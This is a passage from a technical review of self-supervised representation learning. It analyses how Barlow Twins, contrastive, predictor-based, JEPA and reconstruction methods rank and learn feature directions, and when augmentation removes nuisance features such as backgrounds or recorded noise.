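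To find out when such collapse is useful, Ziyin and colleagues built a regression task with two features, only one of which determined the answer. They trained encoders with β = ½ while increasing the noise, then fitted a linear regression with a small penalty on its weights to the encodings of clean inputs. The error fell as the irrelevant feature disappeared when they added noise only to that feature. With equal noise on both features, the error rose as directions disappeared, because the encoder lost the relevant feature too.

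This is a clean demonstration on a very easy problem, since whoever set the noise knew which feature was irrelevant. It still helps reconcile results that seem to conflict. The collapsed networks were worse in the experiments of Hua and colleagues, and Balestriero and colleagues cite work in which the rank of the representation was a good proxy for later performance. However, *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) links stronger augmentation to projector weights of lower rank, and Ziyin and colleagues cite it as evidence that collapse can improve generalisation.

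Rank counts the directions in an embedding regardless of which features they encode. An embedding that lacks colour and one that lacks shape can both have rank 3, but the first is better for recognising objects and the second may be better for telling flowers apart. Rank is likely to be a good proxy for an embedding's usefulness when the lost directions are a roughly random sample of the useful ones, and a poor proxy when the augmentation targets particular features.

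Lowering β can't selectively remove background, the nuisance direction for recognising objects. It removes directions strictly in order of r, from lowest to highest, and background has the highest r of the four. Any β small enough to remove background therefore also removes shape.

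## The order in which directions are learned

With two outputs, the simplified Barlow Twins loss can reach zero on any pair of the four directions in the example, so the course of training decides which pair the encoder keeps. For a loss whose minima all keep the same directions, the path of training matters only if training stops early.

Most losses eventually keep the directions with the highest view correlation r, but near W = 0 they rank directions by the between-sample variance b, which is larger for colour than for shape. An encoder that starts from small weights therefore tends to learn colour early, even if it drops colour later.

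### Barlow Twins from small weights

Simon and colleagues solved this case exactly. They trained a linear encoder on L = ‖WBWᵀ − I‖² by gradient descent in infinitely small steps, which gives

dW/dt = −4(WBWᵀ − I)WB.

Suppose that each output starts out measuring a different eigenvector of B. The equation then splits into one equation per direction. If w is the encoder's weight along a direction (a singular value of W), then

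dw/dt = 4bw(1 − bw²),

and, from a starting weight w₀,

w(t) = e^(4bt) / √(1/w₀² + b(e^(8bt) − 1)).

The quantity bw² is the covariance between an output's values on two views, which the loss pushes towards 1. It follows an S-shaped curve, growing like e^(8bt) at first and then levelling off at 1. For small starting weights it reaches one half at about

τ = −log(w₀²b) / (8b).

With w₀² = 10⁻⁶, the learning times are 0.16 for background, 0.25 for colour, 0.39 for shape and 2.98 for fine detail. The encoder learns colour before shape even though three quarters of colour's variance is augmentation noise, because a does not appear in the equation. If the encoder has only two outputs, background and colour take up both, and it never learns shape.

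Stronger jitter does not change this order as long as the average view stays the same. Converting pictures to greyscale half of the time changes it, because b for colour drops to 1.5 and colour's learning time rises to 1.12, so colour is learned well after shape. The order also depends on the units of measurement, as in PCA.

### Why the starting weights must be small

A random encoder's outputs don't start aligned with the eigenvectors of B. But while W is small, dW/dt is close to 4WB, so the weights along an eigenvector with eigenvalue b grow like e^(4bt), and the ratio of the background weights to the colour weights grows like e^(12t). The smaller the starting weights, the longer this phase lasts and the more completely background dominates the first output to reach full size. After that, other directions can grow only in the part of the output space that background doesn't occupy.

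Simon and colleagues derive informally, but do not prove, that as the starting weights shrink, the path from a random start approaches one of the exactly solved paths. For example, when one output starts with equal weights on colour and shape and zero weight elsewhere, shape ends up with about 1% of the output's between-sample variance at w₀² = 10⁻⁶. At w₀² = 0.01 it ends up with 22%, so the output mixes colour and shape.

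They prove that the solutions reached from small weights are exactly the zero-loss encoders with the smallest sum of squared weights. Zero loss requires w² = 1/b along each learned direction, so the sum is 0.28 for background and colour but 0.36 for background and shape. Gradient descent reaches the smallest sum without explicitly minimizing it, because directions with a larger b grow faster and also require less weight.

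Colour's early advantage is temporary when the minima of the loss depend on r. Under the spectral contrastive loss, the same calculation gives dw/dt = 4w(b − t²w²), where the t on the right-hand side is the total variance, so b again sets the initial growth rates. An encoder with two outputs learns colour at about time 0.19. But the solution with background and colour is only a saddle point of this loss, and the small weight on shape keeps growing. Shape has displaced colour by about time 0.4, so in this example the encoder takes about as long to escape the saddle as to reach it.

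Such waits are typical of training from small weights. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that two-layer linear networks stay near each saddle for a time proportional to the logarithm of the inverse starting scale, then move to the next in a time that doesn't depend on that scale. The same holds for the Barlow Twins solution. However small the starting weights are, bw² takes 0.06 to rise from 10% to 90% for background and 0.09 for colour. With w₀² = 0.01, the two learning times are about 0.03 apart, which is shorter than either rise, so the steps merge.

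### Steps in trained networks

Simon and colleagues first tested the solution on 500 CIFAR-10 images. They took two random crops of each image, which gave 500 positive pairs with 1,200 pixel values per view. The encoder had ten outputs, and its starting weights were about 10⁻⁷. The loss started near 10 and fell in steps of 1, each close to its predicted time.

They then trained ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, on STL-10, a collection of mostly unlabelled photographs. With small starting weights and a low learning rate, the embeddings gained one dimension at a time under Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg. With ordinary settings, the steps were less distinct. The eigenvalues formed a low band and a high band with few in between, and moved from low to high during training, sometimes several at once. The hidden layers, which the theory doesn't cover, showed steps at the same times as the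 embeddings.

To make quantitative predictions for a nonlinear network, they replaced each input x with a fixed list of features φ(x) and kept the encoder linear in those features. The list can be infinitely long because the solution needs only the dot products between the features of two inputs, which define a kernel. For n pairs, a 2n × 2n matrix built from the kernel has the same nonzero eigenvalues as Γ, their finite-sample estimate of B, computed in feature space. The top eigenvectors of the kernel-based matrix give the final embeddings. If the two views in every pair are identical, the result is kernel PCA, which is ordinary PCA on the features φ(x). An infinitely wide network behaves like such a model, with a kernel (the neural tangent kernel) that stays fixed throughout training.

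The theory predicted the ResNet's training poorly from the kernel of the untrained network. With the kernel measured after training, the predicted embeddings captured a little over 50% of the span of the actual ones, for networks with 50 outputs. This overlap is far above chance, but it is weaker evidence for the theory than the steps are, because it is only partial and a kernel measured after training already contains much of what the network learned. Embeddings trained with different losses matched one another about as well as the predicted embeddings matched each of them.

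*Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (2025) objects that work of this kind assumes the network is equivalent to a fixed-kernel model without checking this for each loss. The equivalence fails for one simple contrastive loss, under which the network's output diverges after only logarithmically many steps. For Barlow Twins, the paper gives numerical evidence that the kernel stays nearly constant, so the objection barely affects the model that Simon and colleagues solved.

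In a blog post about the paper, Simon and colleagues mention that the first directions a network learns are sometimes the hue and saturation of a picture's average colour. This fits the example, where colour is learned early, though they present it only as an observation. They also suggest that self-supervised training is slow because directions with small eigenvalues take so long to learn. In the example, fine detail takes almost eight times as long as shape. If they are right, concentrating the gradient on the smallest embedding directions should speed up training.

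### The covariance operator of SimCLR

In an earlier analysis, *Understanding Self-supervised Learning with Dual Deep Networks*, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2020) found that between-sample variance plays a similar role in ReLU networks of any depth trained with SimCLR. For a given layer and view, they combine the layer's input with the derivative of the network's output with respect to that layer. They average the result over the views of each input, then take the covariance of these averages across inputs. They call the resulting matrix the covariance operator.

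They prove that, for a simple contrastive loss (the distance between positives minus the distance between negatives), each training step changes a layer's weights by the operator times the weights. The operator has no negative eigenvalues, so the step amplifies whatever differs between inputs and remains after averaging over views. In a network with a single linear layer, the change is proportional to WB, and the growth rates are proportional to b.

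For InfoNCE with one negative, the operator gives more weight to pairs of inputs whose embeddings are close, and the update has an extra term that depends on the augmentation variance. Tian and colleagues tested a version of the loss without this term and got comparable accuracy on STL-10, so the term probably matters little. They also tried multiplying the positive distance by 1 + κ, which in the linear case changes the growth rate from b to b − κa. Colour would then shrink for κ above 1/3. In their experiments, a slightly negative κ sped up training a little.

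This account is more general than the linear one but predicts less. In a deep network, the operator depends on the weights of every layer, so its leading directions change during training, and the operator at the start of training does not give a fixed learning order.

### Methods with a predictor and no negatives

BYOL and SimSiam use neither negatives nor a covariance penalty. They pass the embedding of one view through a small network, the predictor, and train the result to match the embedding of the other view, which comes from a target encoder. A stop-gradient prevents the loss from changing the target encoder directly. In SimSiam, the target encoder is a copy of the main encoder. In BYOL, it is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the main encoder's past weights, so it lags behind the main encoder.

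A constant embedding minimises this loss, yet training usually avoids it. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, explained why with a linear predictor P and a linear encoder W. With a copied target, the encoder follows

dW/dt = Pᵀ(WB − PWT).

B and T again describe the data completely. The paper then assumes that b and a are the same in every direction, but the equations also split when they differ, provided that A and B share eigenvectors and that P and W are aligned with them. If the predictor multiplies a direction's embedding by p, and α is the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's, then

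dw/dt = pw(b − pt) and dp/dt = αw²(b − pt),

where t is now the direction's total variance. Both changes stop at p = b/t = r, so the predictor learns the view correlation. This makes sense because r is the best factor for predicting one view's embedding from the other's.

The first equation explains why these methods do badly without a predictor or a stop-gradient. Without a predictor, p = 1 and dw/dt = −aw, so every direction that augmentation disturbs shrinks to zero. Balestriero and colleagues report that removing the predictor lowered BYOL's ImageNet accuracy from 68% to 21% and SimSiam's to below 1%. Without the stop-gradient, the encoder's equation contains only shrinking terms, and Tian and colleagues prove that the encoder collapses under mild conditions.

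The equation also shows that the encoder learns nothing if the predictor is perfect from the start, because dw/dt is zero when p equals r. When Tian and colleagues used the optimal linear predictor at every step, accuracy on STL-10 was only about 40%, compared with 74–75% for a predictor trained by gradient descent. A predictor that learns too fast causes a milder version of the problem. Without weight decay, w² − p²/α stays constant, so a direction that starts near zero ends with w = r/√α, and a large α leaves the encoder's weights small.

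Instead of training the predictor, DirectPred sets it from the eigenvalues of the covariance of the predictor's input, essentially by taking their square roots. It reached 72.4% accuracy on ImageNet after 300 epochs, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor.

### From ranking by b to ranking by r

Near collapse, w² is tiny, so the predictor barely changes while the encoder's weights grow or shrink at rate p(b − pt). The value of p then determines which ranking applies:

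| Predictor weight p | Background | Colour | Shape | Fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 1.40 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | −3.00 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

When p is very small, the growth rates are nearly proportional to b, and colour grows faster than shape. At p = 0.2, shape grows faster than colour. A direction grows only if r exceeds p, so at p = 0.5 colour decays to zero while the other three directions grow.

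De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, extend this analysis to joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the embedding of the full input, or of its hidden part, from the embedding of a masked version. In their analysis, a direction escapes collapse when its ratio μ exceeds 1. This ratio is the product of a factor from the data, which plays the part of r, and a factor from the predictor, which is 1/p in the simplest case. The rank of what emerges from the collapsed state can't exceed the number of directions with μ > 1. They confirmed the predicted boundary between collapse and learning in more than 800 configurations, using linear encoders trained on tabular data. They also prove that training the predictor alongside the encoder doesn't change the criterion near collapse.

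That evidence is strong for the linear model but less direct for deep networks. A predictor for transformers, designed to start close to the identity, improved both effective rank and accuracy on four image datasets, including ImageNet. This improvement is consistent with the theory, but the experiments don't test the order or number of the directions that escape.

The effect of the EMA is less settled. In the model of De Melo Costa and colleagues, a target that follows the encoder faster always makes a direction escape faster, but the target's speed doesn't affect whether the direction escapes. *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining* describes collapsed phases lasting thousands of steps, on images and on sensor data, and attributes them to a target that stays too close to the encoder, which suggests that target speed has the opposite effect. Tian and colleagues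 give a third account, in which the EMA slows the early growth of the weights so that the eigenvectors of the predictor and the embedding covariance have time to align. With a predictor forced to be symmetric, accuracy on STL-10 was 75.1% with the EMA and 36.6% without it. With an ordinary predictor the gap was under two points, so the need for an EMA depends on the predictor.

Weight decay adds a threshold. Suppose that α = 1 and that training has made p and w equal, as weight decay tends to do. Then

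dw/dt = w²(b − wt) − ηw,

where η is the strength of the decay. A direction can survive only if η is below br/4, which is 2.03 for background, 0.80 for shape, 0.38 for colour and 0.09 for fine detail. Under InfoNCE the corresponding threshold was b, so shape disappeared before colour. Here colour disappears first.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Demystifying Representation Learning with Non-contrastive Self-supervision*, prove which directions an encoder loses when the data has b = 1 in every direction and augmentation adds noise of variance σ² to only some of them. If the weight decay η is between 1/(4(1 + σ²)) and 1/4, and the starting weights are large enough, the encoder loses the noisy directions and keeps the others. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, stronger weight decay left fewer large eigenvalues.

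With weight decay, w = 0 becomes stable, and a direction grows only if its weight starts above roughly η/b. The settings that Tian and colleagues used on STL-10 correspond to η = 0.013, so a starting weight of 0.001, as in the Barlow Twins example, would be too small for any of the four directions to grow. This may be one reason why Simon and colleagues didn't immediately find steps with BYOL, although real BYOL normalises its embeddings and the linear model does not. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) rederives several of the linear results under weaker assumptions, and its simulations with one-dimensional inputs also sometimes ended in trivial solutions.

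### Depth and noisy features

In the one-layer model, training from very small weights still learns directions in the order set by b. In *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024) asked why predicting embeddings nevertheless seems to favour predictable features over noisy ones, and found that the reason is the encoder's depth. They compared a JEPA with a masked autoencoder, which predicts the missing data itself. Both models had a linear encoder of L layers followed by one more linear layer, which was the predictor in the JEPA and the decoder in the autoencoder. Each feature has two parameters, a covariance λ and a regression coefficient ρ, which equal b and r when the input and the target are two views.

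Let every layer have the same weight u along a direction, so that the whole encoder has weight w = u^L. Their equations then become

du/dt = (b/L) u^(2L) (1 − u/r) for the JEPA,

du/dt = (b/L) u^L (1 − u^(L+1)/r) for reconstruction.

In each case b sets the overall speed, and the last factor slows growth, more strongly for small r. The two methods differ in when this slowing takes effect. The JEPA's target is its own embedding, so only the predictor's weight u has to reach r, whereas the autoencoder's target is the data, so the product of all L + 1 layers has to reach r. In a three-layer network with w₀ = 0.001, each layer starts at u = 0.1. At that point, the last factor already reduces the growth of colour by 40% and that of shape by 12.5% in the JEPA, but by less than 0.1% for both in the autoencoder.

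The table gives the time each direction takes to reach half its final weight, starting from w₀ = 0.001. Times are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Background | Colour | Shape | Fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA, 1 layer | 112 | 169 | 251 | 1,679 |
| JEPA, 2 layers | 2,500 | 4,300 | 5,600 | 38,000 |
| JEPA, 3 layers | 7,800 | 19,400 | 17,800 | 127,000 |
| Reconstruction, 3 layers | 17 | 25 | 37 | 247 |

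With three layers, the JEPA learns shape before colour, while the autoencoder still learns them in the order set by b. Littwin and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations where b and r ranked the features in opposite orders. They also found it with randomly initialised deep linear networks trained in batches.

The reversal depends on the size of the starting weights as well as on depth. As the starting weights shrink, the leading term in the learning time depends only on b, whatever the depth. With three layers and w₀ = 10⁻⁶, the network again learns colour before shape, and it takes six layers to reverse them. Depth also widens the gaps between growth rates, as Jing and colleagues found for two layers, so deep networks that start from tiny weights add directions one at a time. The conditions that give the cleanest steps therefore also favour ranking by b.

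Depth has a more robust effect on the final weights, which don't depend on the initial weights as long as those are small. The final weights are r^L for the JEPA and r^(L/(L+1)) for the autoencoder. With three layers, the JEPA ends with weights of 0.73 for background, 0.51 for shape, 0.22 for fine detail and 0.016 for colour, while the autoencoder gives colour a weight of 0.35. Under the JEPA, the embedding variance of colour is about 0.006, compared with 1.3 for shape, so colour is nearly absent even though no direction has strictly collapsed.

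Littwin and colleagues also apply the theory to video, where the two views are consecutive frames. A slowly changing pattern with little noise has a high r, so a deep JEPA should prefer such patterns. This could be a weakness as well as a strength, since a static background is the slowest pattern. *CaMBRAIN* (2026) uses the same theory to motivate a pretraining method for EEG recordings, which are very noisy, but acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover its encoder.

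All these equations treat each direction separately, which requires the input covariance and the input-target covariance to share eigenvectors. Littwin and colleagues expect real data to deviate substantially from this. *Predictive Closure* (2026) argues that considering a JEPA's features one at a time hides the relationships between them, because the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target. For example, a moving car's next position is hard to predict from its present position alone but easy if the embedding also contains its speed, so a single value of r for position can't describe how predictable it is.

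## When augmentation removes a nuisance direction and when it does not

Changing the loss weights can't remove the background while keeping the useful directions, so the augmentation has to make the background differ between two views of the same picture. Van Assel and colleagues calculated how large this difference must be, both for joint-embedding methods and for reconstruction methods, which predict the original input from an altered copy.

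### The joint-embedding threshold

Their data have k useful directions and noise in all the others. The noise is part of the recorded input, so both views inherit it, just as they inherit a photograph's background. Let g be its variance along one nuisance direction. Augmentation adds ordinary variation with variance θ, which may differ between directions, plus a fresh draw of the same noise multiplied by a number α. Along a nuisance direction, then,

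b = g and a = θ + α²g.

The useful directions contain no noise, so a = θ there. A larger α means that the augmentation imitates the noise more strongly.

The encoder has exactly k outputs. On clean data every nuisance direction would have b = 0, and the encoder would keep the k useful ones. Van Assel and colleagues ask when an encoder trained on the noisy data ends up with the same solution. Since a joint-embedding encoder keeps the k directions with the highest r, every nuisance direction must have a lower r than every useful direction. If δ is the lowest r among the useful directions, this means

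g / (g + θ + α²g) < δ,

or, after rearranging,

α² > (1 − δ)/δ − θ/g.

The nuisance direction with the largest right-hand side sets the threshold. With unlimited data, the condition is necessary and sufficient. With a fixed dataset, the encoder provably approaches the clean solution as α grows.

As in LDA, only the ratio of a to b matters, so if the noise has ten times the variance, the augmentation must add ten times as much variation.

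### The reconstruction threshold

A linear reconstruction model encodes a view v with a matrix E, decodes the result with a matrix D and compares it with the original input x. Van Assel and colleagues assume that the average view is the input itself, which is true of added noise with mean zero. With M = DE, the mean squared error is

Tr(B) − 2 Tr(MB) + Tr(MTMᵀ) = ‖MT^(1/2) − BT^(−1/2)‖² + constant.

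M has rank at most k because the encoder has k outputs. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best M keeps the k largest singular values of BT^(−1/2). When A and B share eigenvectors, these singular values are b/√t, so M keeps the k directions with the largest b²/t.

The calculation for a single direction shows where this score comes from. The best guess of x from v is rv, and making that guess reduces the squared error by rb, which equals b²/t. A direction's score is therefore its stability multiplied by its size. (The solution doesn't fix the variances of the outputs, since the decoder can undo any invertible change to the encoder.)

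Let η² be the lowest b²/t among the useful directions. Every nuisance direction must score below it, which gives

α² > g/η² − θ/g − 1.

Here the noise variance g appears on its own. For strong noise, the required α² grows in proportion to g, so the augmentation must add variance in proportion to g².

### Background against fine detail

Shape and fine detail are the useful directions for recognising objects. Fine detail sets the limit for both methods, with r = 0.6 for joint embedding and b²/t = 0.36 for reconstruction. Background has b = 9, so it ranks below fine detail under joint embedding only if its a is above 9 × 0.4/0.6 = 6. Under reconstruction, 81/(9 + a) must be less than 0.36, so a must be above 216. The augmentation in the example gives background a = 1, which is too small for either method.

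The gap depends on how much backgrounds vary between pictures:

| Background's b | Joint embedding needs a above | Reconstruction needs a above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | no minimum |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| 9 | 6 | 216 |
| 36 | 24 | 3,564 |

The two requirements are equal when the background's b is 0.6, the same as that of fine detail. Van Assel and colleagues state the general result by comparing the variance of each nuisance direction with η²/δ. Reconstruction has the lower threshold if every variance is below this value, and joint embedding does if every variance is above it. When a single useful direction has both the lowest r and the lowest b²/t, η²/δ equals that direction's b. When one useful direction has the lowest r and another has the lowest b²/t, η²/δ lies between their values of b. The result doesn't show which method is better when some nuisance variances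 are below η²/δ and others are above it.

Reconstruction does well against weak noise because it would give a small direction a low score anyway. In joint embedding, the score doesn't depend on the direction's size. A faint watermark that differs between pictures and survives every augmentation has r = 1, so a joint-embedding encoder would rank it above shape.

Colour is the other nuisance direction here, and the existing jitter already gives it a = 18. Joint embedding needs a = 4 to rank colour below fine detail, but reconstruction needs a = 94. With three outputs, both encoders therefore keep background and shape, but the joint-embedding encoder also keeps fine detail, while the reconstruction encoder keeps colour.

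In this model, imitating the noise does no harm, because it adds no variance to the useful directions. Real augmentations are less precise. For example, pasting an object onto a new background may damage fine detail along the object's edge. Suppose each unit of variance added to background also adds ε to fine detail. Joint embedding can rank background below fine detail only if ε is less than 0.6/9, or about 0.067. For reconstruction, the limit is the square of this, about 0.0044. Above these limits, making the augmentation stronger cannot produce the right ranking, so precision matters more than strength, especially for reconstruction.

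### Why labels change the role of data

Van Assel and colleagues also analyse supervised linear regression trained on augmented inputs. For a weight matrix V, the mean squared error over the views equals the error on the average view plus Tr(VAVᵀ). The second term works like the ridge regression penalty, except that it penalises weights more in directions that augmentation disturbs more.

The fitted weight on a nuisance direction is the sample covariance between the noise and the label, divided by a + b. The true covariance is zero because the noise is independent of the label, but with n inputs the sample covariance differs from zero by chance, typically by √(b/n) times the label's standard deviation. The nuisance therefore adds about r²/n times the label's variance to the variance of the predictions.

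For background with a = 1, this fraction is 0.0081 with 100 labelled pictures and 0.00008 with 10,000. Raising a to 216 lowers r to 0.04, and the fraction with 100 pictures falls to 0.000016. In supervised learning, either more data or better augmentation is therefore enough to remove the nuisance.

Neither self-supervised family has labels to show that the noise is irrelevant. More pictures improve the estimates of A and B, but r is still 0.9 for background and 0.6 for fine detail, so a larger dataset only makes it more certain that the encoder will keep background over fine detail. The same holds for reconstruction, where the scores are 8.1 and 0.36.

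The advantage of supervised learning depends on the noise being independent of the labels. If most pictures of cows show grass, the covariance between background and label isn't zero, and training on more such pictures won't stop the classifier from using the background.

### Tests on corrupted data

Van Assel and colleagues first tested the thresholds on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They reduced each digit to 50 principal components and appended 50 components of Gaussian noise, with variances up to 1,000 in the weak condition and up to a million in the strong one. They computed the best linear encoders from the formulas and measured how much the noise changed the error of a linear probe.

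The supervised model recovered its clean performance as either n or α grew, at every noise strength. Joint embedding needed a minimum α but performed well under strong noise. Reconstruction was insensitive to α when the noise was weak and failed when the noise was strong, even with many samples. The same pattern appeared in two other image datasets and a single-cell gene-activity dataset. These experiments confirm that the limiting formulas are a good guide at realistic sample sizes. They don't test the assumptions about noise and augmentation, because the data were constructed to satisfy them.

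A second set of experiments used deep networks on CIFAR-10. Each image received a corruption, such as fog, that stayed the same throughout training. Both views of an image then shared the same fog pattern, so the encoder could use it to match them. SimCLR's accuracy under some corruptions fell from about 80% to 40% as severity increased, while the accuracy of a supervised network with the same augmentations stayed fairly stable under fog and frost.

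Adding more corruption of the same kind, sampled anew for every view, remedied the problem. With fog at severity 4, this raised SimCLR's accuracy from 49.0% to 67.1%. At severity 5, it raised VICReg's accuracy from 43.5% to 70.9%. The added fog didn't have to be as strong as the fog in the data.

Such large gains are good evidence for the mechanism, at least for fog, but the overall count is less convincing. Van Assel and colleagues report that adding corruption helped SimCLR in 67.5% of 80 combinations of corruption and severity. It helped VICReg in 85% of combinations and BYOL in 60%, but they tested these two methods on only four kinds of corruption. They tried two strengths of added corruption in each case. If a case counts as an improvement whenever either strength beats adding none, corruption with no real effect would appear to help about two-thirds of the time by chance. For spatter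 and brightness, adding no corruption worked best. Van Assel and colleagues suggest that spatter is mixed up with the useful features, a case that their theory excludes.

The third experiment compared a reconstruction method, the masked autoencoder MAE, with two joint-embedding methods, BYOL and DINO, on corrupted ImageNet pictures. DINO trains a network to match a slowly updated copy of itself. The table gives probe accuracy at the lowest and highest corruption severity, with the relative drop in brackets.

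| Method | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 64.9 → 46.8 (27.9%) | 61.6 → 44.8 (27.3%) | 64.1 → 51.3 (20.0%) | 25.1% |
| DINO | 68.7 → 60.2 (12.4%) | 67.6 → 59.0 (12.7%) | 69.4 → 64.9 (6.5%) | 10.5% |
| BYOL | 66.7 → 58.7 (12.0%) | 67.2 → 56.4 (16.1%) | 70.1 → 63.8 (9.0%) | 12.4% |

MAE lost about twice as much accuracy as the other two, as the theory predicts for strong noise. But BYOL used a convolutional network while MAE and DINO used vision transformers, so the fairer comparison is between MAE and DINO. These two still differ in their augmentations, which matter as much as the objective in the theory. Pixelation and blur also destroy useful detail instead of just adding a nuisance. The paper is also inconsistent about the method and dataset it tested, with SimCLR and ImageNet in the table caption but BYOL and ImageNet-100, a 100-class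 subset, in the text. The result agrees with the theory but can't isolate the effect of predicting in the embedding space.

### When the encoder has room to spare

The thresholds assume that the encoder has only as many outputs as there are useful directions. With more outputs, nuisance directions take up space in the embedding when a threshold is not met, but the encoder may still keep the useful features. In the example, joint embedding needs three outputs to keep both shape and fine detail, and reconstruction needs four.

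*Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko, 2026) reports this effect in a simulated time series. The study linearly mixed a four-dimensional hidden signal and a four-dimensional distractor into 20 measurements. Each model had four outputs, and a linear probe tested how well these recovered the signal. As the distractor grew, the score of a variational autoencoder, a reconstruction method that also regularises its embedding, fell to about zero, below that of random projections. A JEPA, which predicted the embedding of the next time step, kept a high score throughout.

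The PCA results explain why the autoencoder failed. When the distractor was strong, the first four components did about as badly as the autoencoder, but components five to eight recovered the signal better than the JEPA did. Reconstruction had therefore preserved the signal, but the distractor had pushed it into lower-ranked components. Potapov and colleagues then built an autoencoder with extra outputs and a trainable gate that selects the four most predictable ones. It matched or beat the JEPA, although it had trouble when the distractor was absent.

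This is a fair objection to blaming the reconstruction loss alone. But the improved model still uses predictability to choose among the outputs, which supports the idea that variance is a poor criterion. The test is also small and linear, with a known number of signal dimensions.

*VJEPA* (2026) describes a similar experiment and draws the contrast more sharply. It argues that reconstruction behaves like PCA and has to model a strong distractor, while prediction in the embedding space behaves like CCA and ignores noise of any magnitude. The claim about prediction holds only for noise that is hard to predict. In the simulation of Potapov and colleagues, the distractor's correlation from one step to the next is 0.9. By the ranking, a predictive encoder should keep the signal over the distractor only if the signal's correlation is above 0.9.

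### High variance and masking

How much this matters for real pictures depends on whether their useful features have high or low variance. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested this by filtering the pictures before training a classifier. They projected TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, onto its principal components. A network trained on the top components, with 90% of the pixel variance, reached 45% accuracy. One trained on the bottom components, with only 20% of the variance, reached 55%. (The two sets overlap, which is why the shares add up to more than 100%.)

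The mismatch between the features favoured by reconstruction and by classification was larger for images with backgrounds, for finer classes and at higher resolution. For images without a background, the two favoured much the same features. Autoencoders learned the top components first and the more informative ones only after long training.

Features with little variance have little effect on the reconstruction error. In the example, the total variance between inputs is 19.6, and leaving out fine detail raises the smallest possible error by only 0.36. Balestriero and LeCun found something similar in deep autoencoders trained on ten ImageNet classes. Adding a classification loss to the embedding raised accuracy without changing the reconstruction error, and accuracy at a given error ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

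They also prove that adding Gaussian noise of equal variance in every direction doesn't improve the features of a linear autoencoder. The reason is the same as for joint embedding. When the noise is equal everywhere, a direction's score rises with b, so the directions are ranked as in PCA. Masking can change this order, and they cite a rise in MAE's ImageNet accuracy from about 50% to 74% with masking.

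Masking acts like added noise that is uncorrelated between pixels. Suppose each pixel is set to zero with probability p, independently of the others. The average view is then (1 − p)x instead of x, but the decoder can correct for this factor. After the correction, the noise has covariance p/(1 − p) times the diagonal of B, so each pixel gets noise in proportion to its own variance.

In one example, a nuisance affects a single pixel with variance 9, and a useful feature moves four pixels together, each with variance 1.5. The feature's variance along its direction is 6, less than the nuisance's 9, so an ordinary autoencoder with one output keeps the nuisance. Masking three quarters of the pixels makes a equal to 27 for the nuisance but only 4.5 for the feature. The scores become 81/36 = 2.25 for the nuisance and 36/10.5 ≈ 3.4 for the feature, so the autoencoder keeps the feature instead.

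*The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) studies models that predict only the hidden part, for which the advantage is greater. Encoding noise in a single pixel does not improve their predictions, because the other pixels carry no information about it. The paper proves that masked prediction can recover a shared feature in cases where PCA fails. This result qualifies the threshold of Van Assel and colleagues, whose reconstruction model covers added noise but not masking.

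Masking does not remove background features, because a background also changes many pixels together, so masking favors it just as it favors an object. Balestriero and LeCun found that the best mask size differed between datasets, and that masks larger than a single pixel made the features worse on handwritten Arabic digits. Masking also does not guarantee robustness to pixel noise in practice, since MAE lost over a quarter of its accuracy to Gaussian noise in the experiment above.

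### Imitating noise of unknown form

To add noise that imitates the noise in the data, one has to know what that noise is like. In microscopy this is difficult, because bright pixels are usually noisier than dark ones, by an amount that depends on the instrument. Patil and Wang (2026), in *Breaking Noise Shortcuts in Self-Supervised Learning via Noise-Aligned View Generation*, propose a method called SEANA that estimates what it needs from the noisy pictures themselves. It produces each view in four steps:

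1. Rescale the pixel values with a learned curve that makes the noise equally strong at every brightness.
2. Estimate the clean picture with an existing denoising network.
3. Add fresh Gaussian noise.
4. Undo the rescaling.

The curve has only 130 parameters. SEANA learns it by hiding pixels and predicting them from their neighbours, so it needs no clean pictures.

On fluorescence images of human cells, SEANA raised the accuracy of identifying a cell's stage of division by up to 28.6 percentage points over standard training and by up to about 27 points over training on denoised images. To check that the encoder had become less sensitive to noise, Patil and Wang corrupted each CIFAR-10 test image eight times and compared the embeddings. Under strong Gaussian noise, the share of embedding variance due to noise fell from 11.5% to 6.3%, averaged over BYOL, SimCLR and VICReg.

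The method of Van Assel and colleagues lowers r by leaving the recorded noise in both views and adding new noise, so b stays at g and only a rises. SEANA first removes most of the recorded noise, which lowers b, and then raises a. Patil and Wang write that meeting the alignment threshold makes the noise in two views independent, given the clean picture. This is false in the original model, where both views share the recorded noise at any α, but much closer to true for SEANA.

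Removing the noise without adding any back gave no improvement over standard training. The ranking by r may explain why. A denoiser leaves small errors, and if these are the same in both views, their r stays high however small they are. Fresh noise lowers it. Adding noise without the learned curve was even worse for some methods and made BYOL collapse.

The method assumes the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so it suits camera and microscope noise but not backgrounds, which a denoiser is designed to preserve.

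### Positive pairs that are wrong for the task

The errors discussed so far arise when positive pairs share something they shouldn't, such as a background. Errors also arise when pairs differ in something the task needs, as when colour jitter changes a flower's colour. By the earlier formula for squared VICReg, lowering the weight on invariance preserves more of the flower's colour, but it doesn't remove a shared background, which stays at the top of the ranking.

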